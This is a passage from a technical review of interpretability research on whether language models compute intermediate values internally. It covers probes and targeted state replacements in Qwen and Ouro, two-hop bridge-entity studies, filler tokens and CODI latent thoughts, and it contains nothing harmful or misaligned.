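The first form of this test compared how accurately a probe read the two values, and it failed its positive control. Merin had Qwen2.5-7B write short solutions such as "b = 5, a = 6", where b is a sum or difference of two digits. The model wrote b correctly 91% of the time, so its hidden state one token earlier should have contained b, but the test did not detect it. A probe at that position could read even random functions of the two digits with 99% to 100% accuracy, so it could not read b much more accurately than those.

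The replacement measures how much of the variation in the hidden states each value explains, after removing what copies of the inputs explain. Write V₊ for these shares in problems that need the sum and V₋ for those in problems that need the difference. The test statistic is

I = ½ [V₊(a + b) − V₊(a − b) + V₋(a − b) − V₋(a + b)].

A bias toward differences that is present in every problem cancels out. Merin divides I by N, the average share that the needed value explains, and requires a ratio of at least 0.30. Merin set this threshold by generating 420 sets of artificial hidden states that contained copies and generic mixtures but no computed value. The highest ratio among them was 0.19, which Merin multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up.

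Merin finalized the new test before trying it on fresh controls. The test detected values the model was about to write in both Qwen2.5-7B (ratio 0.65) and Mistral 7B (ratio 0.48), and it raised no false alarms in 420 new artificial sets. Merin chose Mistral after seeing the other results, to replace a smaller Qwen model that was too inaccurate to score.

The new test's result was unclear three tokens before the models wrote b, so an unclear result is not evidence that a value is absent. In small transformers trained from scratch, the test gave positive results at positions where the value was readable but unused, and for one of 270 further artificial sets. A positive result is therefore evidence that a value is present, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention.

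### Replacing one value inside the state

Swapping a whole hidden state between problems moves everything in it, including copies of the inputs. Merin instead replaces only the part that represents the candidate value. The average hidden state for each possible value shows which directions distinguish one value from another. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, h is the state in one problem and h′ the state in its partner, the new state is

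h + UUᵀ(h′ − h).

This intervention is called a clamp. In the controlled version, Merin first removes from U the directions that represent the copied inputs, because otherwise the clamp could change the answer by changing a copy. Merin compares each clamp with replacing the whole state, which should have the largest effect, and with replacing the state along random directions, which should have almost no effect.

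The most useful check was a two-hop question, because its middle step never appears in the text. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country where a given city is located, so the country is the middle step, or bridge entity. For 1,038 cities, Merin replaced the country at two positions and counted how often the model named the replacement country's capital.

| Position | Country readable | Whole state replaced | Only the country replaced |
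|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the city's name | 94–96% from layer 8 | 85% | 79% |
| Last token of the prompt | 92–100% from layer 12 | 0% | 0% |

The replacements were made after layers 8, 12 and 16, and replacing the country along random directions had no effect. The model uses the country at the city's name. The country is just as readable at the end of the prompt, but replacing the whole hidden state there, at layers up to 20, did not change the answer. A researcher who probed only the last token would therefore find the correct country where the model does not use it.

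The country is a strong signal that barely overlapped with the copied city name. The clamp can miss a value that is faint or lies mostly along the same directions as the inputs. In one of the small transformers, removing the copies also removed so much of the value that it appeared unused, but the same clamp changed the answer in 97% of pairs when the copies were left in.

### Huginn and Ouro

Looped language models seem a natural place to look for internal steps, since each loop could carry out one step. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), which follows eight such models loop by loop, describes what happens to their hidden states as largely unexplored.

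Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn problems like 2 × 3 + 1 to answer directly. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should rise in the rankings of possible output tokens before the answer, 7. In the 67 correctly answered problems they analyzed, both rose within the first few loops. The answer generally ranked higher at first, but in most problems the intermediate result overtook it around the sixth loop. On GSM8K, accuracy without written steps rose only from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, then levelled off. With written steps, it was at least 25%.

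Lu and colleagues conclude from this that there is little evidence of internal steps, but they accept that it does not rule them out. Their readings depended heavily on the method. For the same hidden state, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while a second lens, which first passes the state through Huginn's two final layers, gave digits. They also looked only at the last token, although a model that reads 2 × 3 + 1 from left to right could work out the 6 before it reaches the 1. Huginn solved 19% of the full set of problems, so there may have been little multi-step arithmetic to find.

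A lens can also miss content when it is aimed at a state too much later in the computation. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) uses lenses made from linear maps that estimate how small changes in one hidden state affect a later one. Wang and Reid gave models the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which refers to Italy without naming it. Ouro-2.6B runs all of its 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at its final state showed only punctuation in the first three loops, but lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful content, including Italy, from the second loop on. In Huginn, a lens worked across only about two loops. Interventions along the lens directions changed both models' answers as predicted, so at least some of this content affects what they write.

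None of this shows that each loop performs a step. Blayney and Arroyo (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many looped models each layer's output settles towards its own fixed point, and that each loop repeats stages much like those of an ordinary model. Once the outputs have settled, further loops cannot be carrying out further steps. Higher accuracy with more loops is ambiguous evidence too. Merin found that Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on GSM8K when answering directly rose from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four, but nearly all of the gain came in the second loop, which also improves Ouro's scores on tests without arithmetic.

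Even a successful probe of these models may find only information that is already in their written text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained probes on the early part of an Ouro model's written reasoning to predict whether its final answer would be right. A language model that read the same text predicted this about equally well, so much of the information was available without looking inside the model.

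### An unwritten sum in Ouro

Merin gave Ouro-1.4B word problems with answers of the form a + b − c. In one, Maya has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and uses 13, which leaves 47. Ouro never writes the intermediate sum, 60. Merin supplied the first digit of the answer, 4, and examined the state from which Ouro would produce the 7. The sum a + b was readable from that state, by about 21 percentage points more than copies would explain. It was not readable before the answer began.

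In the twin problems, the friend takes stickers away, so the needed value is a − b. The figures below are the percentages of the remaining variation that each value explains.

| Value | Problems that need a + b | Problems that need a − b |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| a − b | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The needed value explains a larger share in both columns. The ratio is 0.63, and it stays above its threshold when Merin also removes what carrying and borrowing explain, though the sum's lead in the first column then shrinks to 0.1 points. These shares are tiny compared with the 11–15% that a value explained when a model was about to write it.

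The result also has a second possible explanation, because a + b equals the answer plus c. Here, 60 is 47 + 13. Ouro might compute 60 and subtract 13, or it might reach 47 another way and hold a mixture of 47 and 13. No probe can distinguish the two, because the value is 60 in both cases.

Interventions did not settle whether Ouro uses the sum. Replacing a + b after the third loop changed the written digit to the predicted one in 1.7% of pairs, compared with 90% for replacing the answer. By then, an intact answer might override a change to the sum, so Merin also replaced the sum after each of the first three loops. A single early replacement would not have been enough because later loops undo it, which is consistent with Wang and Reid's finding that Ouro rebuilds its content in every loop. With repeated replacements, the digit changed in about 4% of pairs for the sum, 91% for the answer and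 0.3% for random directions. Merin's original rule classed the sum as unused, but it compared the sum with a − b, which was a poor control. Replacing the sum had enough effect relative to random directions that it can't be dismissed, but too little to count as use.

Merin found no clear sign that Ouro instead keeps a running total at the end of the sentence that gives b, before it reads c. Replacing the whole state at every token after b in that sentence changed the answer in 0.1% of pairs, while replacing the state at b's token changed it in 91%. Ouro seems to take b directly from where the text mentions it, though it may also form a total at the end of the sentence.

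### Whether models find sub-answers before writing them

The same difficulties affect a claim about models that do write their steps. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. They asked whether a model already has B = 5 when it finishes reading the question or finds it only while writing the solution. They trained a probe for every token and layer, and counted a value as found once a probe exceeded 90% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, probe accuracy before the solution began was at most 50.5% for B and 17.9% for A. During the solution, it reached 100% for B and 97.4% for A. The researchers concluded that the model computes both values as it writes.

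An earlier version of the work, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), concluded nearly the opposite, that models solve single-step parts in advance, because probes could read the same kind of sub-answer with 99.7% accuracy before the solution began. For the later version, the researchers made sure that no expression in the test problems, such as 2 + 3, had appeared in the probe's training problems. The earlier paper mentions no such precaution, so its probe could have learned to associate traces of 2 and 3 with 5, which probably explains most of the difference.

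Patching the states where the probe succeeded changed the final answer every time, which had seemed to support the earlier conclusion. But those states were at the token of the digit that differed between the two problems and at the separator after it, so the patch replaced the digit along with any sub-answer. In the later version, patching the equation for B in the question had almost no effect on the B that the model wrote. But the written solution repeats 2 + 3 before giving 5, so the model could work from the repeated text whether or not it already had the result.

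Merin repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and also used a shorter format in which the solution goes straight to the sub-answer. Replacing the state at the end of B's equation then changed the written B in 96% of pairs, and replacing only the copied digit had the same effect. Replacing B's directions changed the written B in 30% of pairs, but in only 2% after Merin removed their overlap with the copied digit. Almost all of the 30% therefore came from the copied digit, which makes it weak evidence of an early sub-answer. The addition–subtraction test gave unclear results before the solution began, so Merin could not tell whether the model had already computed B.

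For direct answers, Merin found a test that does not depend on finding B's directions. Take two problems with the same answer:

| | Equation for A | Equation for B | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | A = 1 + B | B = 3 + 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Second problem | A = 2 + B | B = 3 + 1 | 4 | 6 |

If the tokens after B's equation carry the value of B, moving their states from the second problem into the first should give 1 + 4 = 5, which is the answer to neither problem. Merin replaced the whole state, in every layer, at all five tokens between B's equation and the position that produces the answer. The predicted answer appeared in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs, compared with 88–90% when the state was replaced at the token for the differing digit. The model evidently does not pass B along as a separate value after processing the equation, although a probe could read B with up to 58% accuracy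 at the last token of the prompt.

When the two problems had different answers, the same replacement produced the partner's answer in about 8% of pairs, mostly through the final equals sign. The model may therefore begin to form the answer slightly before the last position. The digits' own tokens kept affecting the answer up to layer 23 of 28, so the model brings the numbers together late. It could then compute B and A in quick succession or look up a memorized answer for the three digits. Merin's tests don't distinguish between these possibilities. For direct answers, the result fits the view of Kudo and colleagues that the model does not work out B in advance, but Merin tested only one model, on single-digit problems it answered correctly.

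### Earlier findings under these controls

Failed readings are the least reliable, including those Yu made at the last token of the large prompted model. Yu's problems share a format, which should make values easier to read than in varied word problems. But when Merin ran a standard probe on problems in Kudo and colleagues' fixed format, the probe read one of the copied digits only 59% of the time at the last prompt token, while a method using minimal pairs read it there every time. Yu's failure to read values in the large model is therefore weak evidence that the model guessed.

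When a probe can read a value from a model, its accuracy should be compared with what a probe could achieve from copies of the inputs alone. Bai and colleagues' probes recovered column totals at a position where the multiplication network also gathers the right digits. A weighted sum of two random digits accounts for about five-sixths of the variation in their product, so the probes are evidence of multiplication only if their errors are well below those of predictions from weighted sums of the digits. In Yu's trained model, the values became readable in the order of calculation. Simple copying does not predict that order, but gradual mixing of the inputs might, because later values depend on more of them.

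Whole-state patching gives stronger evidence than a probe, but it can also transfer inputs that the model has only copied. When Satariyan and colleagues swapped states between additions inside a multiplication, the swapped state might have held the lower digits instead of the carry they produce. This is less likely for swaps after the fifth of six layers, which worked best, because only one layer was left to turn digits into a carry.

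Fu and colleagues largely avoided this problem when they corrected a looped network, because they mixed in the bridge entity's own embedding rather than a state from another question. That embedding contains no information about the first entity or relation in the question, so the gain in accuracy must have come from the second loop using the bridge entity itself.

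## Whether language models resolve the middle step of a two-hop question

The small looped networks learned only a few thousand made-up facts, and their training data showed them how to combine two facts at a time. Language models learn from ordinary text, and two-hop questions are commonly used to test whether they compute intermediate values too. In "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is", the middle step, called the bridge entity, is John Lennon, and the answer is Yoko Ono. Lennon appears in neither the question nor the answer, so a model that uses him must have retrieved him from its weights. Researchers can also ask for each fact separately to distinguish a model that lacks one of the facts from a model that has both but fails to combine them.

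A small network can learn to find the bridge entity in its lower layers and look up the answer in its upper layers. A language model may work the same way, or it may have learned the answer to the whole question as a single fact.

### Right answers without the bridge entity

Many documents mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so training may link the song directly to her. Other answers are easy to guess. If a question asks for the official language of the country where a singer was born, a model that always answers "English" will often be right. In both cases the model can answer correctly without identifying the bridge entity.

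Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to remove such questions. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested each model on two incomplete versions of every question. For the question "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is", the first version omits the song, leaving "The spouse of the performer is". A model that still answers "Yoko Ono" has guessed a well-known name. The second version omits the performer, leaving "The spouse of 'Imagine' is", and a model that gives the same answer may have linked her directly to the song. They dropped every question that a model answered correctly in either form.

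This filter can miss a direct link that is too weak to produce the answer alone but strong enough to help the model answer the full question. A stricter test excludes questions that a model could guess and questions whose first and last entities may have appeared together in the training text. Developers rarely publish their training text, so researchers search large public collections of documents instead. On the remaining questions, the best models of the time answered about 80% correctly when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. These figures cover only questions for which the model could recall both facts separately.

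Wang and colleagues' storage argument may partly explain this gap. They argue that a network gains from a second copy of a fact only if enough training examples use that fact as the second step. Ordinary text often connects people, cities and companies to facts about their countries, but it probably connects a person's birth year to another event of that year less often.

### Evidence from inside the models

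In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each step separately in three Llama 2 models, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test for the first step, they replaced a different song, such as "Thriller", with "Superstition" and checked whether the logit lens then gave Stevie Wonder a higher score at the end of the song's title. It did in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. To test for the second step, they altered the hidden state to raise Wonder's score further. In about 60% of cases, this moved the model's output closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

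Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Two unrelated effects with rates of 70% and 60% would coincide 42% of the time, so these averages are not evidence that the steps work together. But the results varied widely between types of question. For up to 23% of the 52 types, both effects occurred in more than 80% of cases. Larger models showed the first step more often, but not the second.

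Biran and colleagues then used a method called Patchscopes to find out when each step happens. The method inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt that describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in turn, and the model continues by describing whatever the inserted state represents. Given the state from the end of "Imagine", the model described the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. The final answer usually became readable in later layers, at the last token of the question.

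This order may explain why a model fails even though it can recall both facts. If it identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not store the fact about his spouse. To test this, the researchers copied a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier layer at the same token and let the model continue from there. This method, called back-patching, gives the model another chance to use the layers that hold the missing fact. The table shows the average layer at which the bridge entity first became readable and the percentage of wrong answers that back-patching could correct.

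| Model | Layer, right answers | Layer, wrong answers | Corrected at first entity | Corrected at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41 | 42 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39 | 47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57 | 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63 | 62 |

The corrections show that many of these models had the facts they needed and could reach the answer with more processing. The evidence that they found the bridge entity too late is weaker. Only three of the six models identified it markedly later on the questions they got wrong. Pythia 6.9B identified it slightly earlier on those questions, yet back-patching at the first entity corrected more of its errors than of any other model's. The test for a correction is also lenient, because a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers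 worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so some corrections may be due to chance.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Changing the model's representation of the bridge entity gives more direct evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features (patterns of activity with a recognizable meaning) that represent Texas. When they replaced these with the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A model that had only linked Dallas to Austin would still have answered "Austin".

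They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the one through Texas. The model can therefore use both the bridge entity and a shortcut to answer the same question, so there may be no single answer to which one it relies on. A US state is also a favourable bridge entity, much like the countries on which models did well in the stricter test. Merin's replacements in Qwen2.5-7B, which changed the capital in most cases, also used countries.

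### Questions with three and four hops

If models take the steps in order, each bridge entity should become readable before the entities that depend on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using Patchscopes on GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B with questions of up to four hops. They analyzed questions that the model answered correctly and for which it could also recall every fact separately. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable in Llama 3 8B. The first bridge entity was read at the end of the question's subject, and the answer at the question's last token.

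| Hops | First bridge entity | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The two-hop result agrees with what Biran and colleagues found. But in four-hop questions, the answer became readable before even the first bridge entity did. The researchers conclude that models do not resolve the hops strictly one after another. They propose that the early layers recall many likely entities at once, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them.

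A model does not necessarily use an answer as soon as it becomes readable in the hidden states. The researchers also replaced hidden states with states from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. Replacing early states at the last few tokens strongly reduced the probability of the right answer in GPT-J, but in Llama 3 8B it had much less effect than replacing states at the subject. Yet on average the answer appeared before the first bridge entity in Llama 3 8B, while in GPT-J the answer to a four-hop question still appeared about four layers after it. The early answer in Llama 3 8B may therefore be mostly a guess that the model does not depend on.

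The questions make such guesses likely. Liu and colleagues did not remove questions that a model could answer through a direct link, and a question that ends by asking for a country's language already narrows down the answer. Their result is good evidence against assuming that models always find entities in the order of the hops, but weak evidence that the models reach their answers without the bridge entities.

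### Teaching a model new facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem of unknown training text by inventing facts. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on facts about 693 fictional couples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 couples, the training data also included the two-hop question of where the first person's spouse was born, answered with and without written steps. For the other 243, the models learned only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop question for the test.

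All four models learned the single facts and answered the test questions well when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they could not combine the facts, and their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two open models, where the researchers could measure the probabilities of answers, the right city was about as probable as a city taken from another test question.

Two attempts to help Llama 3 8B answer two-hop questions internally also failed. In one, the researchers trained only the lower layers on facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and only higher layers on facts of the form "Hay was born in Showing", so that the facts would be stored in the order the two steps use them. In the other, they added a loss term that pushed the hidden state at layer 10 to represent the bridge entity. The model learned to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones.

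Putting both facts in the same training document or in the prompt did help. But a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn to link Russ directly to Showing, so its success after training on such documents may come from a shortcut.

The most informative experiment combined a new fact with a familiar one. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked for the creator or release year of that person's favorite language. The model had learned these familiar facts from ordinary text. The experiment used 17 sets of about 20 new facts and 63 types of question. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the familiar ones. Without written steps, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly.

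Neither shortcut can easily explain this success. Nadia is fictional, so no document in the original training text links her to Scala's creator, and the new training never mentioned him. To check whether the model was just favouring well-known programmers, the researchers compared its loss on the correct answers with its loss on random answers, and the correct answers had a much lower loss. A general preference for famous names would not favour the right programmer for each fictional person, so the model must have used what it had learned about Nadia.

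Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine separately learned facts as long as one comes from ordinary training. But the new fact always came first in their experiment, so they did not test a familiar fact followed by a new one, such as a real person's spouse and an invented fact about that spouse. The small networks of Ye and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues could use an isolated fact as the first hop but not as the second. If language models have the same limit, they would fail in the untested order. The limit would also explain why they failed on the fictional couples, where the second fact was always new.

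The training data for the couples did little to favor learning a general method. It contained 450 two-hop facts and the 900 single facts used in them. The ratio of two-hop to single facts, which Wang and colleagues call φ, was therefore only 0.5, too low for the two-stage method to save any storage. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio may have been too low, though ordinary text may not have a higher one.

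They suggest another cause for the failure. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the model to represent Hay as an output, while learning where Hay was born teaches it to look up the birthplace from Hay as an input. The two representations of Hay may not match, as happened in Fu and colleagues' looped network. This may also be why storing the facts in the right layers did not help. The higher layers had learned to respond to Hay's name in the question, not to the representation of Hay that the lower layers retrieved.

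### Newer models and unrelated facts

By January 2026, some models could answer many questions that join unrelated facts. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Very few documents are likely to connect Tesla's age at death with radon, so a model is unlikely to have learned the answer as a single fact.

Other questions in the same test also begin with a numerical fact, such as an atomic number or how many seats a state has in the House of Representatives. The number then identifies an element, a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of an award in a particular year. A third hop might be to the state's flower or the winner's birthday. Every template has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The test also avoids phrases such as "17th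 US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson, turning two hops into one.

GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. The table shows the percentages for two later models. In the filler conditions, the prompt included a count from 1 to 300 after the question, and the models still had to answer immediately after the count.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
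|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. If Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy had fallen by the same proportion with each extra hop, it would have answered almost 20% of them correctly. The sharper fall is consistent with the model having too few layers to complete all the steps, although four-hop questions may also be harder in other ways. Missing facts are unlikely to be the main problem. Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse than Opus 4 without written steps, recalled 99.7% of the single facts and answered 97% of the questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning.

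Gemini's results are slightly less certain because users cannot switch off its reasoning. The test required Gemini to start with the answer and counted any response containing reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning might still have been hidden, but if Gemini had been writing out steps, it would probably have done better on four-hop questions.

In a related test, Gemini 3 Pro gave the right sum for 89% of questions that asked it to add two recalled numbers, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so for 86%. When the question instead asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum, their scores fell to 36% and 7%. Both models can name an element from its atomic number, but they often fail when they have to look something up using a number they have just computed.

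Later models have improved further. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on every problem in a hand-picked set of multi-hop questions, while GPT-6 Astra did well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. This fits Astra's long time horizon on tasks without written steps, which is probably already around 25 minutes. The trend measured by Ward and colleagues would have reached that length only by 2030. Higher scores on questions that join unrelated facts are good evidence that models combine the facts, but they do not show which layers do this or how the models represent the intermediate number.

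### Small models trained on a trillion tokens

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found much less ability in smaller models. He trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of web text, and tested them before any further training. The test prompt, about 100 tokens long, listed the birth years of three people, then matched each of three other people to one of the first three by birth year. For example, if Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model had to give 1987 as Bob's birth year.

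Guessing one of the three years would score 33%. Even with the best learning rate, every kind of model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five points of that. Those transformers reached about 50%, but they lost most of their advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The difficulty was in the extra hop, since all the models found the required year at least 99% of the time when the prompt stated it directly and contained no unrelated text.

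This test measures a different ability from the question about Tesla, because the prompt contains every fact and the model doesn't have to recall any, which might make the task easier. When the prompt contained tables of all the facts and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than three-quarters of the four-hop ones. The failure of Allen-Zhu's models therefore doesn't reflect a general limit of transformers, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the skill.

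The amount of training probably matters too. Llama 3 8B, which could combine a new fact with a familiar one, is the same size as Allen-Zhu's largest models but was trained on about 15 times as many tokens. It was also further trained to follow instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in training because models learn the skill slowly from ordinary web text.

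### What filler tokens hold

A count from 1 to 300 contains no information about Tesla or radon, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute. At each layer, the computation at a filler token can use the question and any earlier filler tokens. Unlike written steps, filler does not let the network carry out a longer chain of steps, because each layer can only use the output of the layers below it.

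*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined these positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with filler, which in most conditions was dots or a counting sequence.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a recalled number to a given one | 54 → 72 | – |
| Add two recalled numbers | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
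| Give a letter of an unnamed city or element | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Filler before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model uses the filler to process the question. Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter questions but not on addition.

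Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to the filler tokens while the models added two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The first number was most readable in the early filler tokens and the second in later ones. When the answer was right, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the models had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

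In the chain of equations, the intermediate values appeared in successive layers, in the same order as without filler, but spread across many positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the token for it. Filler therefore seems to spread the usual computation over more positions rather than act as a hidden version of the written steps.

To test whether the models use these positions, the researchers replaced what later tokens read from the filler with the equivalent from another question. In one test, the two questions added the same number to different recalled numbers. With 100 dots as filler, the replacement moved the other question's answer from 96th to 11th place among DeepSeek V3's possible outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In another test, both questions added two recalled numbers and differed only in the first number. Making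 the replacement at only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable had 93% of the effect of replacing all the filler, while making it at the other 41 positions had little effect.

The content of the filler positions clearly influences the answer, and most of that influence comes from where the lens decodes the number. But like Merin's whole-state swaps, these swaps also transfer anything else those positions hold, such as traces of the element's name. They are therefore better evidence that the models use the filler than that they use the decoded numbers.

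The letter questions are the most similar to the two-hop questions about songs and singers. One asks for the last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state, which requires the model to identify Chandigarh without naming it. Brauer and colleagues ranked the tokens that the lens found across the filler, without specifying in advance which city or element to look for. When the model answered correctly, the right name was among the top two word tokens in 67% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 62% for Kimi K2.

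A second language model that read the 50 highest-ranked tokens found the name more often, in 93% and 90% of cases, but it may have inferred some of these names rather than found them in the list. In the task with two recalled numbers, the researchers replaced the correct numbers in the token list with random ones. The second model still identified both correct numbers in 39% of cases for DeepSeek V3, probably from element names that remained in the list. The lower figures are therefore the better measure of how often the bridge entity itself can be read from the filler.

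## Whether latent thoughts hold the steps they replace

The latent thoughts in Coconut and CODI are vectors, and the model finishes each one before reading it back as the next input. This lets it carry out a longer chain of steps than filler tokens allow. With six vectors, the model could work out one intermediate value after another, as it would in writing. It could also store the same value several times, or work out its answer directly from the question and barely use the vectors.

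### Two values in six vectors

The best evidence that particular vectors hold particular steps comes from a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B. Researchers gave it 1,000 three-step word problems, built from 20 templates and the numbers 1 to 10. In one problem, a team of 3 takes on 5 new members, and then every member brings in 2 more people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens shows the 8 at the third of the six vectors and the 16 at the fifth. It doesn't show the 24 at any of them, which makes sense because CODI's training leaves the last step out of the written solutions.

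To test whether the model uses these values, the researchers replaced single vectors with averages from other problems. Replacing the vector at the third or fifth position lowered accuracy when the other problems had different intermediate values, but had no effect when they had the same values. Replacing the vector at any other position had no effect in either case.

The researchers also replaced the fifth vector with the average for a different second value. The model then gave the answer implied by the new value much more often than after a random replacement, but still not very often. The question still implied the original answer, and the model can partly rely on the question.

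They therefore blurred the numbers in the question by averaging the hidden states there over 50 versions of each problem. Accuracy fell from 55% to almost zero. Putting back the original latent thoughts raised it to about 20%. Latent thoughts averaged over problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well, but those averaged over problems with different values did not help.

This is good evidence that the two vectors carry what the model needs for these problems. It is less certain that they carry only the 8 and the 16. The patching tests used just ten sets of numbers, so problems that shared intermediate values may often have shared their starting numbers too. All the problems had the same number of steps, which makes it easier for a model to give each step a fixed place.

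### Longer chains with known values

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, varied the number of steps. They trained a small CODI network, with three layers and six latent thoughts, on a calculation that multiplies by a new input and adds 1 at each step:

s₁ = x₁, sₜ = sₜ₋₁xₜ + 1 (mod 50).

For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate value s₂ is 55 modulo 50, which is 5, and the answer s₃ is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

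On these two-step chains, Liang and Pan could read s₂ with the logit lens at all six latent thoughts. They could not read the last input, x₃, there, and the position that produces the answer attended to x₃ directly. When they changed x₃, restoring the original hidden states at the latent thoughts never recovered the right answer, but restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer always did.

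They ran two more tests to find which positions supply s₂. In one, they swapped in a hidden state from a problem with the same x₃ but a different s₂, and counted how often the network gave the other problem's answer. In the other, they hid the latent thoughts and the markers around them from the answer position, leaving one visible at a time. With all of them hidden, accuracy was 3.8%. The figures below are percentages.

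| Position | Other problem's answer after a swap | Accuracy with only this position visible |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the thoughts | 90 | 5 |
| Thought 1 | 80 | 87 |
| Thought 2 | 72 | 97 |
| Thought 3 | – | 94 |
| Thought 4 | – | 80 |
| Thought 5 | 0.5 | 47 |
| Thought 6 | 0 | 28 |

The columns differ because the thoughts hold copies of the same value. A swap at the marker spreads to every later vector, whereas a swap at the fifth thought leaves the earlier copies intact. The network repeats the value because it has six vectors and only one intermediate value to store. A probe can read that value, s₂, at the marker after the second layer, before the network feeds back any vector. In this case, an ordinary forward pass carries out the step, and the latent thoughts pass the result along.

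On three-step chains, most of the trained networks formed both intermediate values. The first was readable early in the latent thoughts and the second near the marker that ends them. On chains of four or more steps, the lens usually recovered only the last value before the answer, and sometimes the last two. This was still true at 31 steps, where Liang and Pan also tried between 1 and 20 latent thoughts and up to seven layers. Adding latent thoughts did not reliably lead the network to represent more steps.

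Even this partial trace seems to come from the written solutions used in training. It remained when Liang and Pan removed the loss term that matches the student's hidden states to the teacher's, but disappeared when they also stopped training the network to write out the steps. Yet a three-layer network trained only on answers showed all the intermediate values of a five-step chain, at the positions of the inputs. That result is fragile, because a five-layer version showed almost none of them.

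### Which chains a model can compress

Liang and Pan explain the missing values by how much information a chain preserves about its earlier values. Modulo 6, multiplying by 3 and adding 1 turns every even number into 1 and every odd number into 4. If the next step multiplies by 2 and adds 1, both become 3, so every starting value gives the same result. Modulo 5, the same two steps give a different result for each starting value.

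| Starting value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
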